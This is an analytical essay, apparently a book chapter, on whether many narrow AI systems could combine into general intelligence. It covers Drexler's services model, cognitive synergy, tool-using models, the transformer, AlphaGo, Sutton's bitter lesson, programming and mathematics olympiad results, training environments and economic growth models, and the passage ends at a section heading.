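The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) gives the most detailed account of how general ability could come from many bounded systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he calls his model "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document, and large services call on smaller ones. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover it. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service performs yet.

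Drexler's services can draw on broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, would translate better if it had learned philosophy, history and chemistry. He calls it bounded because it uses that knowledge only to translate the text it is given.

One reason he expects specialised parts is that human organisations work that way. A company can do what no individual could by dividing the work among people who know different things, and there would be little point in merging the daily work of organic chemists with that of financial managers. He adds that machine-learning systems sometimes divide their work without anyone designing the division. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small networks, called experts. The experts started out alike but specialised during training, often in peculiar features of grammar and meaning.

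The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a company's specialists are people. If the office floods, an accountant can carry the files upstairs, ring the insurers and learn to work a pump, although nobody hired her to do any of this. In a company made of narrow machines, none could take on tasks it wasn't built for. Companies show that general intelligences do better when they specialise, but they don't show that specialised parts can do without general intelligence.

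Drexler proposes a service that develops new services for tasks the existing ones can't do. When someone requests such a task, this slower and more expensive system trains a program to do it. A broader and even more expensive system supports it by doing AI research to find designs and training methods that might work.

Suppose an olive grower wants a program to recognise a new tree disease from photographs. Drexler lists the jobs such a request involves: interpreting it, asking about anything unclear, suggesting a design, building and testing the program, then monitoring and upgrading it in use. Clarifying the request might mean asking the grower whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm. If nobody has photographed the disease yet, the service building the program has to detect that and get examples some other way.

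The argument depends almost entirely on this one service, because without it the collection covers only the tasks that somebody thought of. Adding the service makes the collection general, but the generality comes from that one member, which already has an open-ended ability to deal with new problems. Drexler more or less agrees. He equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, and writes that a broad, extensible and integrated set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence".

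Drexler would add that development can also be split into narrower jobs, such as choosing an algorithm or recommending a network design. But the same problem then applies to the development tools, since a fixed set of them can build only the kinds of program their makers had in mind, and some requests will fall outside those kinds. In 2019 he expected fundamental innovations, and even the definition of what automated searches should search through, to depend on human insight for some time, so people would have filled the gaps his services left.

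His main purpose was to show that general ability does not require a single agent with goals of its own, and this could well be true. Even so, an emergency brake would not count as part of that general ability. A thousand more narrow systems like it would bring the development service no closer, unless some of them helped people build it.

### Parts that work only together

A general mind might consist of separable parts and still show little of its ability until almost all of them were in place. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, illustrate this with a machine that needs ten components. It has human-level intelligence with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and may hardly be able to do anything with six or seven. They call this dependence "cognitive synergy", and they stress that nobody has a list of such components.

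The invented figures below compare two ways components might combine. In the first, each component adds a tenth of the total. In the second, each missing component halves what the rest can do.

| Components in place | Ability if they add | Ability if each gap halves the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 3% |
| 8 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the final component adds half of the machine's ability. A team with eight components would have done most of the construction, but its machine would still have little ability. Fourati builds a similar assumption into his score for AGI, which heavily penalises a system for its weakest abilities.

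Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy". They suggest that for any particular task, a simple program built only for that task will beat an unfinished general machine. A component that has to work with many others needs more internal flexibility than one that works by itself, so it is harder to build. Goertzel found that in OpenCog, his own AGI project, adapting a process to work closely with the others usually took more effort than preparing a similar process for separate use.

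Tests of partial progress therefore don't work. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine enters an unfamiliar American house and makes coffee, which requires finding the coffee maker and the coffee and working out what the buttons do. Some AGI researchers think only a nearly general system could manage this, while others suspect a special-purpose robot could. According to Goertzel and Wigmore, the only way to find out who is right is for many people to try hard for a long time to do it with narrow methods.

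The other consequence concerns progress as part. If the components of a general mind have to be built to work together, programs built to work alone are the wrong components. A chess program can search through millions of positions, but it has no way to use a memory of last week's conversation or pass its plan to a language system. Engineers who wanted planning in a general machine might have to start again, and the chess program would not count toward the ten.

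This theory is awkwardly convenient for people who are building an AGI and have no impressive results yet. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they have proved nothing and would love a rigorous test to show sceptics and funders. A reader who assessed people with brain injuries gave them some support, writing that damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory because it needs all of them to work together.

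Language models are a problem for the strict version. In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories and less than half marks for working memory and vision. If the strict version were right, a system with those gaps among the ten components should be nearly useless, yet people use GPT-5 for many kinds of work. A defender can reply that it does fail where the missing component matters, as in a job that takes weeks and depends on remembering what happened in the first week. That seems fair, but it is a weaker claim, because it allows that an incomplete machine can be useful and that people can see progress before the last component is in place.

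### General models with specialised tools

Developers now combine general and narrow systems directly. In 2023, Goertzel mentioned an early case, GPT-4's ability to use Wolfram Alpha, a program that does exact calculation. By 2025 and 2026, leading models routinely searched the web, ran code and operated other software during long tasks.

A developer gives the model a description of each tool. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues, perhaps with another request.

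In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini, working alone, solved 92.7% of the problems in that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. When it could also run programs in the language Python, it solved 99.5%. The tool therefore added about seven points, but Python alone would have solved none of the problems, because something has to read each one and write the program.

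The narrow part matters more in AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions go back to the models as starting points. One result was a way of multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where repeated use of a well-known method from 1969 takes 49. The models write the programs that the evaluator scores, but without those scores there would be no reliable way to pick the good programs out of many plausible ones. People had to supply a suitable evaluator for each problem, so the system could work only on problems whose solutions a program can check.

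GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a similar case. The model scored much higher in the harness with OpenAI's own features, but neither harness could have played a game without the model.

Tools in these systems mostly add accuracy, speed or access to information. A model that can call a chess engine will beat any human at chess but will be no better at anything else. The breadth comes from the model, which interprets the request, chooses a tool, may detect a result that looks wrong, and attempts tasks for which no tool exists. Sometimes it writes and runs a small program for such a task, a modest version of Drexler's service for developing services. Without the model, only a set of programs and their descriptions would remain. A person could use them in much the same way by taking over the general part of the work.

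Narrow programs can become parts of a general system, just as a calculator adds to what an engineer can do. But the engineer's general intelligence does not come from the calculator. The number of tools a model can call is a poor measure of how general it is, and more tools would not make up for an inability to tell when to use them.

Some large models are divided into experts, like the translation system Drexler described. This seems to support Minsky's picture, because a network with broad abilities contains many limited parts. But training shaped those parts together; they did not come from existing products. Unlike a spam filter, which works alone, an expert that responds to certain patterns of grammar would be useless outside its network.

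### A network the size of the planet

Susan Schneider, whose criticism of the linear model came up earlier, thinks intelligence may also arise across the internet as a whole. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) describes how this could happen in three steps. First, AI becomes "hyperintelligent", a category in which she includes today's chatbots because they far exceed people in some respects. Second, at least one such system becomes a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes the leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them. Third, people become part of this global brain by acting as nodes, sending it information and responding to what they get back. A brain implant would connect them, but a phone with a social media account is enough.

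Schneider believes the first and third steps have already happened. She finds the second hard to judge because a global brain could have hidden capacities, but thinks it will likely happen within five to ten years if current trends continue. Her main example is Google, whose search, email, maps and translation already share data and adjust to one another. Companies have strong commercial reasons to link such services more closely.

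She compares a global brain to an economy or a flock of birds, where patterns appear that nobody would expect from the behaviour of individual members. These comparisons suit a system that nobody controls, but they are less helpful for understanding generality. Large networks can adapt in impressive ways and still do only one kind of thing. A flock can turn away from a hawk without a leader, and a grain market can adjust to a drought that most buyers have never heard about, but neither can learn to translate a letter.

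Schneider's account does not depend on narrow systems combining to produce general intelligence. Her definition requires a global brain to have many of the human brain's capacities, including memory, attention and reasoning by analogy. She also argues that linking services requires AI that is more general, since something has to connect what a camera records with a voice message and a page of text. People supply the rest of the general intelligence, as they do in Vinge's idea of a superhuman network that includes its users. Without the people and the general models, the remaining sensors, databases and controllers could still exchange data, but they could handle only what their designers had foreseen.

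## What narrow projects have contributed to general systems

A narrow project can help bring about general intelligence without becoming part of it, as lens-grinding helped medicine. Large language models are the most general systems anyone has built, and several of the methods behind them came from narrow projects. However, some of the most celebrated narrow projects contributed almost nothing to them.

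### What Deep Blue left behind

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, one of the supposed first steps that Mitchell lists, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The machine examined up to 200 million positions a second. It searched through sequences of moves and replies, usually about twelve moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. It then scored the final positions and chose the move that led to the best score it could force.

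To save time, Deep Blue stopped examining a move once it had found a strong enough reply to it. This shortcut works in many two-player games, but researchers had worked it out decades earlier. IBM's engineers mostly added techniques specific to chess. They built 480 chips that could only generate chess moves and score positions, and grandmasters helped them tune about 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king. None of this is useful for building a language model. The team probably learned things about running hundreds of processors together that helped elsewhere, though such contributions are hard to trace.

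According to *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), hand-written programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not anticipated, and by the 1980s this had led to an impasse. Many researchers then began designing algorithms for tasks they could define mathematically. Such an algorithm works on any problem that fits the definition, so people in other fields can reuse it, unlike a rule about pawns, which is useful only in chess programs.

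### From translation to language models

Translation is a narrow task too, but one method designed for it became the basis of nearly all general language models. In the mid-2010s the best translation programs were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. The summary tended to lose details of long sentences. Each step also depended on the result of the one before, so extra processors did little to speed up training.

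In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio eased the first problem with attention, which let the network give more weight to the source words most relevant to the next word it produced. In 2017 "Attention Is All You Need", by a team of eight, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading.

A transformer calculates three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. Take the word "it" in "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big". The network compares the query for "it" with the key of every word in the sentence, which produces a score s for each word. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

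weight of word j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

Suppose only three words mattered, with scores of 2 for "trophy", 1 for "case" and 0 for "big". Their weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The network mixes the three values in those proportions, so its new description of "it" draws mostly on "trophy". Training, rather than hand-written rules, sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values.

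During training, the network can do this calculation for every word at once, which suits hardware with thousands of small processors. The team trained its largest model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and that model beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by a clear margin.

The formula works on anything that engineers can turn into a sequence of lists of numbers, including patches of a picture or the amino acids in a protein, because nothing in it refers to German or even to words. The team seems to have suspected this, since it also tested the transformer on grammatical analysis and planned to try images, audio and video.

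The other main ingredient, next-word prediction, had an equally narrow past. Speech recognisers in the 1970s used models of which words tend to follow which to choose between phrases that sound alike, such as "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach". Translation programs used such models to pick the more fluent of two candidate sentences. In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books, then adapted it to several language tasks with a little extra training for each. GPT-3, released in 2020, could often do such tasks without the extra training.

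Predicting text turned out to be a good way to learn many things at once. A program that reliably continues "The capital of Peru is" needs some geography, and one that continues "17 + 5 =" needs some arithmetic. The people who built the speech recognisers didn't need this kind of knowledge and only wanted a better guess at the next word.

The graphics processors came from another narrow business, rendering video games. Game consoles are not part of general intelligence, but millions of players helped pay for faster chips, and researchers later found that the same chips were good at training neural networks.

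For decades, most work on machine translation consisted of compiling dictionaries, writing grammar rules and correcting errors in particular language pairs. Very little of that work survives in a transformer, so crediting translation research in general with leading to language models would be too generous. Researchers reused one design from it because that design solved a problem that other tasks shared.

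### What AlphaGo passed on

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a mixed case. It searched through possible continuations using two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated who was winning. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. This second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

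DeepMind then removed the parts that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and in December 2017 AlphaZero used one algorithm for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Fabius Maximus' blog post *Machines take another big step to superintelligence* (2017) reprints the researchers' summary, which contrasts this approach with chess programs that used scoring rules refined by human experts over several decades.

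AlphaZero was a general method that produced narrow players. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that mastered chess could not play Go. AlphaGo Zero took roughly as much computing to train as GPT-3 but could only play Go, whereas GPT-3 could write code and translate. AlphaGo Zero had learned only from Go, while GPT-3 had learned from internet text about almost everything.

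Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. AlphaGo made reinforcement learning famous, but the technique is decades older, so AlphaGo was at most one influence among several. AlphaGo's method of searching through possible moves has carried over less well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had tried a similar search while developing its reasoning model R1 and had run into trouble. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, while a language model chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It is also much harder to judge a half-written argument than a Go position.

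Reinforcement learning, like AlphaEvolve, works best where a program can check the result. A program can use the rules of Go to determine who won, but no program can grade an essay or a business plan nearly as reliably.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from histories like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that methods that use ever more computing eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving this way.

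The argument depends on the falling price of computing. Suppose a program with an expert's rules performs as well as a plain program with eight times the computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, the plain program catches up in six years for the same money. By then the expert's rules may also be a hindrance, because they make the program complicated and harder to scale up. Sutton says that researchers keep building in their knowledge because doing so is satisfying and always helps at first.

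Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an approach that relied on statistics and far more calculation beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton also counts Deep Blue as a success for general methods, because its massive search beat programs built around human understanding of chess. Deep Blue did rely more on computing than those rivals, but it also contained 8,000 hand-tuned features, which made it more dependent on chess experts than AlphaZero was.

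If Sutton is right, a narrow project is likely to contribute to general systems when its method improves with more computing power and does not depend on the details of the task. A better emergency brake usually comes from knowledge of brakes, radar and roads, so it would contribute little.

The rule is less strict than it sounds, because every successful system includes some human design. Sutton himself mentions that modern vision networks build in convolution, which applies the same small filter all over a picture. That design reflects human knowledge about pictures. He also chose his examples from fields where computing eventually won, so they don't show how long the wait will be in other fields or whether enough data will exist.

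### A programming olympiad with and without hand-built strategy

Two pairs of results from competitions for school students seem to test the lesson directly. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the first pair. OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants have ten hours to write programs for six hard problems and may submit up to 50 attempts at each.

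OpenAI started with o1, a general reasoning model, and gave it more reinforcement learning on programming. Its engineers also designed a strategy for the contest:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and generate 10,000 candidate programs for each.
2. Run the candidates on 256 test inputs written by the model, and group the ones that give identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups, with penalties for errors.
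4. Submit the best candidates in turn, beginning with the hardest subtask.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer model, without this strategy. o3 generated 1,024 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360 points.

| System | How it chose what to submit | Attempts per problem | Score |
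|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | the hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | most computing spent | 50 | 395.64 |

With 10,000 attempts, o1-ioi would have won gold, so it was already writing good programs and mainly had trouble identifying them. The strategy for selecting programs only partly made up for this. Without anyone designing the step, o3 learned in training to check its work by writing a slow but simple program for the same problem and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one.

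This fits Sutton's account well, since the hand-built strategy helped and then became unnecessary. But o3 also had much more reinforcement learning and more recent training data, and OpenAI does not report a score for o3 with the old strategy added. The result shows that a better-trained model can do without the strategy, but not how much of the improvement, if any, came from leaving it out.

Ratings from the programming website Codeforces show roughly how much each part of the earlier system contributed. Extra training on programming raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the rest of the selection strategy raised it to 2214. A filter that any programmer might think of therefore raised the rating more than either the extra training or the more elaborate selection. o3 was rated 2724.

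Hand-built strategies are also still in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-level score on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. The method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn, much as o1-ioi did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports a similar result on the same contest. Imitating worked solutions raised one model's score from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning added only 11 points. Five rounds of correcting its own programs, using a procedure the researchers designed, then raised the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

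Sutton could fairly reply that generating thousands of programs is search, which he recommends. Only the grouping and ranking rules are built by hand, and they seem most useful for models that are not yet good at checking their own work.

### A mathematics olympiad in two successive years

In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages. The systems then took from minutes to three days per problem, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

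AlphaProof descends directly from AlphaGo. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm and treated a proof as a game in which each move is a step in the formal language Lean. A program can check every step in Lean, so AlphaProof could train on millions of problems with each attempt marked as a success or failure.

A year later DeepMind entered a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, in a mode called Deep Think that explores several lines of thought at once. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold.

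A general model had overtaken two specialists within a year, though the comparison is inexact because the 2025 problems were different and Gemini had improved in the meantime. DeepMind had also prepared it for the contest with extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and general hints on olympiad problems. Specialised systems kept up too, and later that July the start-up Harmonic announced that its prover had solved five of the same six problems in Lean.

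This pair is also a poor test of Sutton's lesson, because AlphaProof already relied on the methods he favours, search and learning from practice. The change in 2025 was that people no longer had to translate the problems. Some of the experience carried over through people, since Thang Luong, who led the 2025 effort, had earlier helped lead the work on AlphaGeometry.

### The ladder of generality

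The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a useful way to sort such cases in a 2025 paper arguing that AI is a "normal technology". They describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", where each new rung is a method that reduces the effort of getting a computer to do the next task. The lowest rung is single-purpose hardware. Above it are programmable computers, then machine learning, which replaces hand-written rules with examples, and then models that developers train once on broad data and users can instruct in ordinary language.

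Their idea can be put as a small formula. If a method costs F to develop and c for each task it is applied to, then automating N tasks costs

F + N × c.

Automating one more task adds 1 to N and requires another c of work. Moving up a rung lowers c for every later task. The figures below are invented, leave out F, and assume that a company has 5,000 hours of work available.

| Method | Hours per task | Tasks automated |
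|---|---|---|
| Writing rules by hand | 1,000 | 5 |
| Collecting examples and training a model | 100 | 50 |
| Instructing a general model | 1 | 5,000 |

A company that writes rules for a sixth task has automated that task, but the seventh will still take 1,000 hours. If progress means making the next task easier to automate, Deep Blue made none. AlphaZero made a little, for games and other problems with exact rules, and the transformer contributed to much more. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Communications of the ACM, similarly says that pre-trained models turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology that people configure for particular uses.

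The ladder is a better guide than a count of automated tasks, but c can fall for some tasks and hardly move for others. Narayanan, in slides from a talk about the paper *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that most tasks aren't like chess and that AI now has to learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why this takes time for something like a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent. Developers have to wait for it to fail in real conditions before they can learn from that, and people may not want it to fail on them.

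A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that progress toward AGI itself requires much more work on products and their adoption. On that reading, a legal research tool could also contribute by helping developers find where a general model fails with real clients. A thermostat would contribute less, because engineers would mostly learn about heating from its failures.

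It also matters whose effort is counted. If a user can automate a task with one sentence only because the developer paid experts for months to prepare the model for that sort of task, much of the effort has moved from c into F. The textbook Deep Learning with Python says that more than 25,000 people are employed full time to review language models' failures and write better answers. It compares the work to whack-a-mole, because slightly rewording a question can bring a corrected error back.

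### Training on thousands of narrow tasks

Developers now spend heavily on this kind of preparation. They commission "environments", which are practice versions of real work with a task and an automatic way to score the result. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis lists imitations of the messaging program Slack, the email service Gmail and the sales software Salesforce. Companies can combine these, so that a model writing code might receive a colleague's request on Slack halfway through. Each environment is narrow, and people disagree about whether thousands of them together can produce a general system.

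Mechanize is a start-up that builds environments for reinforcement learning (RL). In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare today's RL with language models before GPT-3, when developers had to adapt a model to each task separately and it failed at other tasks. Training on a huge variety of text ended that need. They expect that practice in thousands of varied environments will likewise produce models that can act and adapt quickly to tasks they have never practised.

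The founders estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek's R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. If developers used a thousand times as much computing in the same way, the practice would amount to about 6,000 years of human work, which the founders round up to 10,000. They compare this with the labour that went into major software such as the game Grand Theft Auto V.

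To get that much practice cheaply, they propose "replication training", where a model reproduces an existing program from a detailed description. Scoring is simple in principle, because the copy either behaves like the original or doesn't. They admit that good tests are hard to write, that copying software exactly is an unusual job, and that the models probably wouldn't be good at managing people or planning outside software. They also sell training environments, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

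DeepMind had tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2021 with XLand, a simulated world that generated its own maps and tasks. *Proposal*, a forum post that suggested measuring how such training scales, describes the resulting agents as somewhat competent across that world. The agents were still far from being able to do office work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks that teaching models to use particular software, such as Excel or a web browser, is a sign that AGI is not close. People learn on the job and do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. Patel argues that if models will soon be able to do the same, teaching them these tools beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent.

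Patel tells of a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel agrees but thinks this misses the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and next week's small task will be different. People are valuable at work because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these tasks. Models still need one, so c, in the terms of the ladder, is still too high.

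Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice tasks to the expert systems of the 1980s. Companies paid specialists at that time to turn their knowledge into rules, and now they pay them for worked examples. Sutton's essay seems to support this criticism, since he ends it by calling for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. But learning by trial and error in a simulated office is also the kind of method he recommends, so the essay can be cited in support of either side.

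The dilemma leaves out the possibility Mechanize is betting on, which is that models learn how to learn on the job through practice. GPT-3 learned to pick up tasks from a few examples, although nobody had trained it specifically to do this. A reader of Patel's essay replies that enough varied practice might produce agents that can work out an unfamiliar situation while keeping notes for themselves. The reader adds that many copies could learn together. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, a skill that takes someone 100 hours would take the model 100,000 hours, but 20,000 copies could collect that experience in five hours each. This wouldn't work for skills that nobody can practise in parallel, and the reader gives winning a war as an example.

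Patel treats the spending as evidence that developers expect models to keep learning poorly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company might pay for models to practice Excel simply because customers want help with spreadsheets this year, whatever it expects of models in five years. Patel grants that teaching common tools once could be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn them, but says most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

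### Whether practice at one thing helps with others

Both positions depend on transfer, which is improvement on tasks that a model did not practise. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that did well on mathematics, and found that for most of them, gains in mathematics had not transferred to other kinds of task.

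To find out why, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind. The fine-tuning scores are for the version that imitated the stronger model's full reasoning.

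| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

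Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model mathematics, but imitation more than halved its score on the simpler tasks. Huan and colleagues found that imitation had changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning had. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to use words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so". It seems plausible that this difference explains the lower score, because training a model on its own solutions probably changes its existing behaviour less than training it to copy somebody else's.

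The positive result is smaller than the averages suggest. On a planning test, the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after reinforcement learning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain in other reasoning. The low starting score may be partly because the model hadn't learned to present its answers properly, and imitation raised the score just as much. Without that test, the average gain in other reasoning is about 9.5 points, against 26 in mathematics. A conversational question-answering test similarly raises the average in the last row, where the other three tests gained 4 points on average. Training on a single narrow subject still produced some transfer.

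OpenAI's programming paper also reports gains outside contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, o1 outperformed an earlier version of the model, and o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points. OpenAI took this to show that reasoning skills extend beyond competitions. But o3 had far more training of every kind, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from practice at contest problems. OpenAI also said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability, in part because leading models had seen some of its problems in training.

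These results suggest that narrow training sometimes helps with other tasks but not always, since the same problems broadened one copy of a model and damaged another. They don't settle the dispute between Mechanize and Patel, which is about the number of different kinds of practice. A direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total amount of practice, and then compare how fast they learn jobs from outside all three sets. Mechanize's theory predicts that the copy trained on 1,000 kinds would learn fastest. If it did no better than the copy trained on 10, each further environment would automate one more task without making the next one cheaper to automate.

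## Whether automating task after task leads to explosive growth

Narrow machines might transform the world, even if they never add up to a general one, if each made the economy grow a little faster. In the extreme case, called a growth explosion, the growth rate keeps rising. Income doubles in 35 years if it grows by 2% a year, but in less than three if it grows by 30%. In some models the rate rises so fast that income becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result only means that growth gets extremely fast before something outside the model stops it.

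Automation has not led to explosive growth so far. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, the economist Charles Jones (2026) pointed out that American growth has stayed at about 2% a year through 150 years of automation, including electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. He suggested that growth might have slowed without those inventions, and that AI may be only the latest one to keep it from slowing.

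### Production as a list of tasks

Economists usually study automation by treating production as a list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Running a restaurant, for instance, involves buying food, cooking it, serving it and washing up. How automating one of these tasks affects the restaurant's output depends on how well doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

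The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures this. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio in which they use two goods when the relative price changes by 1%. If butter becomes 1% more expensive relative to margarine, and bakers cut their ratio of butter to margarine by 3%, σ is 3. For left and right shoes, σ is 0 because people buy one of each whatever the relative price.

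With two equally important tasks, in amounts a and b, output is

Y = [½ a^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ b^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose a is the cooking and b is the serving. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. A machine then multiplies the amount of cooking, while the amount of serving stays the same:

| Cooking | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times as much | 266 | just under 2 |
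| infinite | infinite | 2 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 2, enough cooking can make up for any shortage of waiters, which is unrealistic for a restaurant. If σ is 0.5, output can at most double, however fast the kitchen gets. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

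Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in 2019. In their version, machines take over tasks at a pace set in advance, and neither machines nor people get better at any given task. As Jones and Tonetti summarise, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and new ideas. The 2026 paper adds machines that get better at their tasks and an attempt to measure how much automation has already happened.

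### What infinite productivity would add

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some group of tasks, which accounts for a share s of the economy. If σ is below 1, Jones and Tonetti show that this multiplies total output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The automated tasks drop out of the sum because an infinite amount raised to a negative power is zero, so only the remaining share, 1 − s, limits output. The table applies the formula to three cases from the paper, treating 95% of tasks as 95% of the economy in the last one.

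| What machines do infinitely well | s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work | one third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1% bigger. Unlimited cognitive work would add about 19% (the paper prints 18%). Even infinite productivity at 95% of tasks would multiply output by only 3.6, roughly as much as 65 years of ordinary 2% growth.

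The formula holds the amount of other work constant, but if machines did all the office work, many former office workers would take up building, nursing or teaching. If that raised the amount of other work done by a quarter, output would grow to about 1.49 times its original level (1.19 × 1.25) instead of 1.19 times, which is still a finite gain.

Whether automation leads to explosive growth depends mostly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour that run from about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that σ for tasks must be lower, because these estimates also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.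 We would expect this if σ is below 1, since extra computing is then worth less and less when other things are scarce.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, tried a much wider range of values. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a forum post, he estimated that if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 1,000, output would rise 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. He based his estimates on the pandemic, when many people suddenly did their usual work from home. But that shift only changed where they worked. It is hard to see how it could show that more remote work would make up for a shortage of in-person work such as plumbing.

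### What automation did between 1950 and 2023

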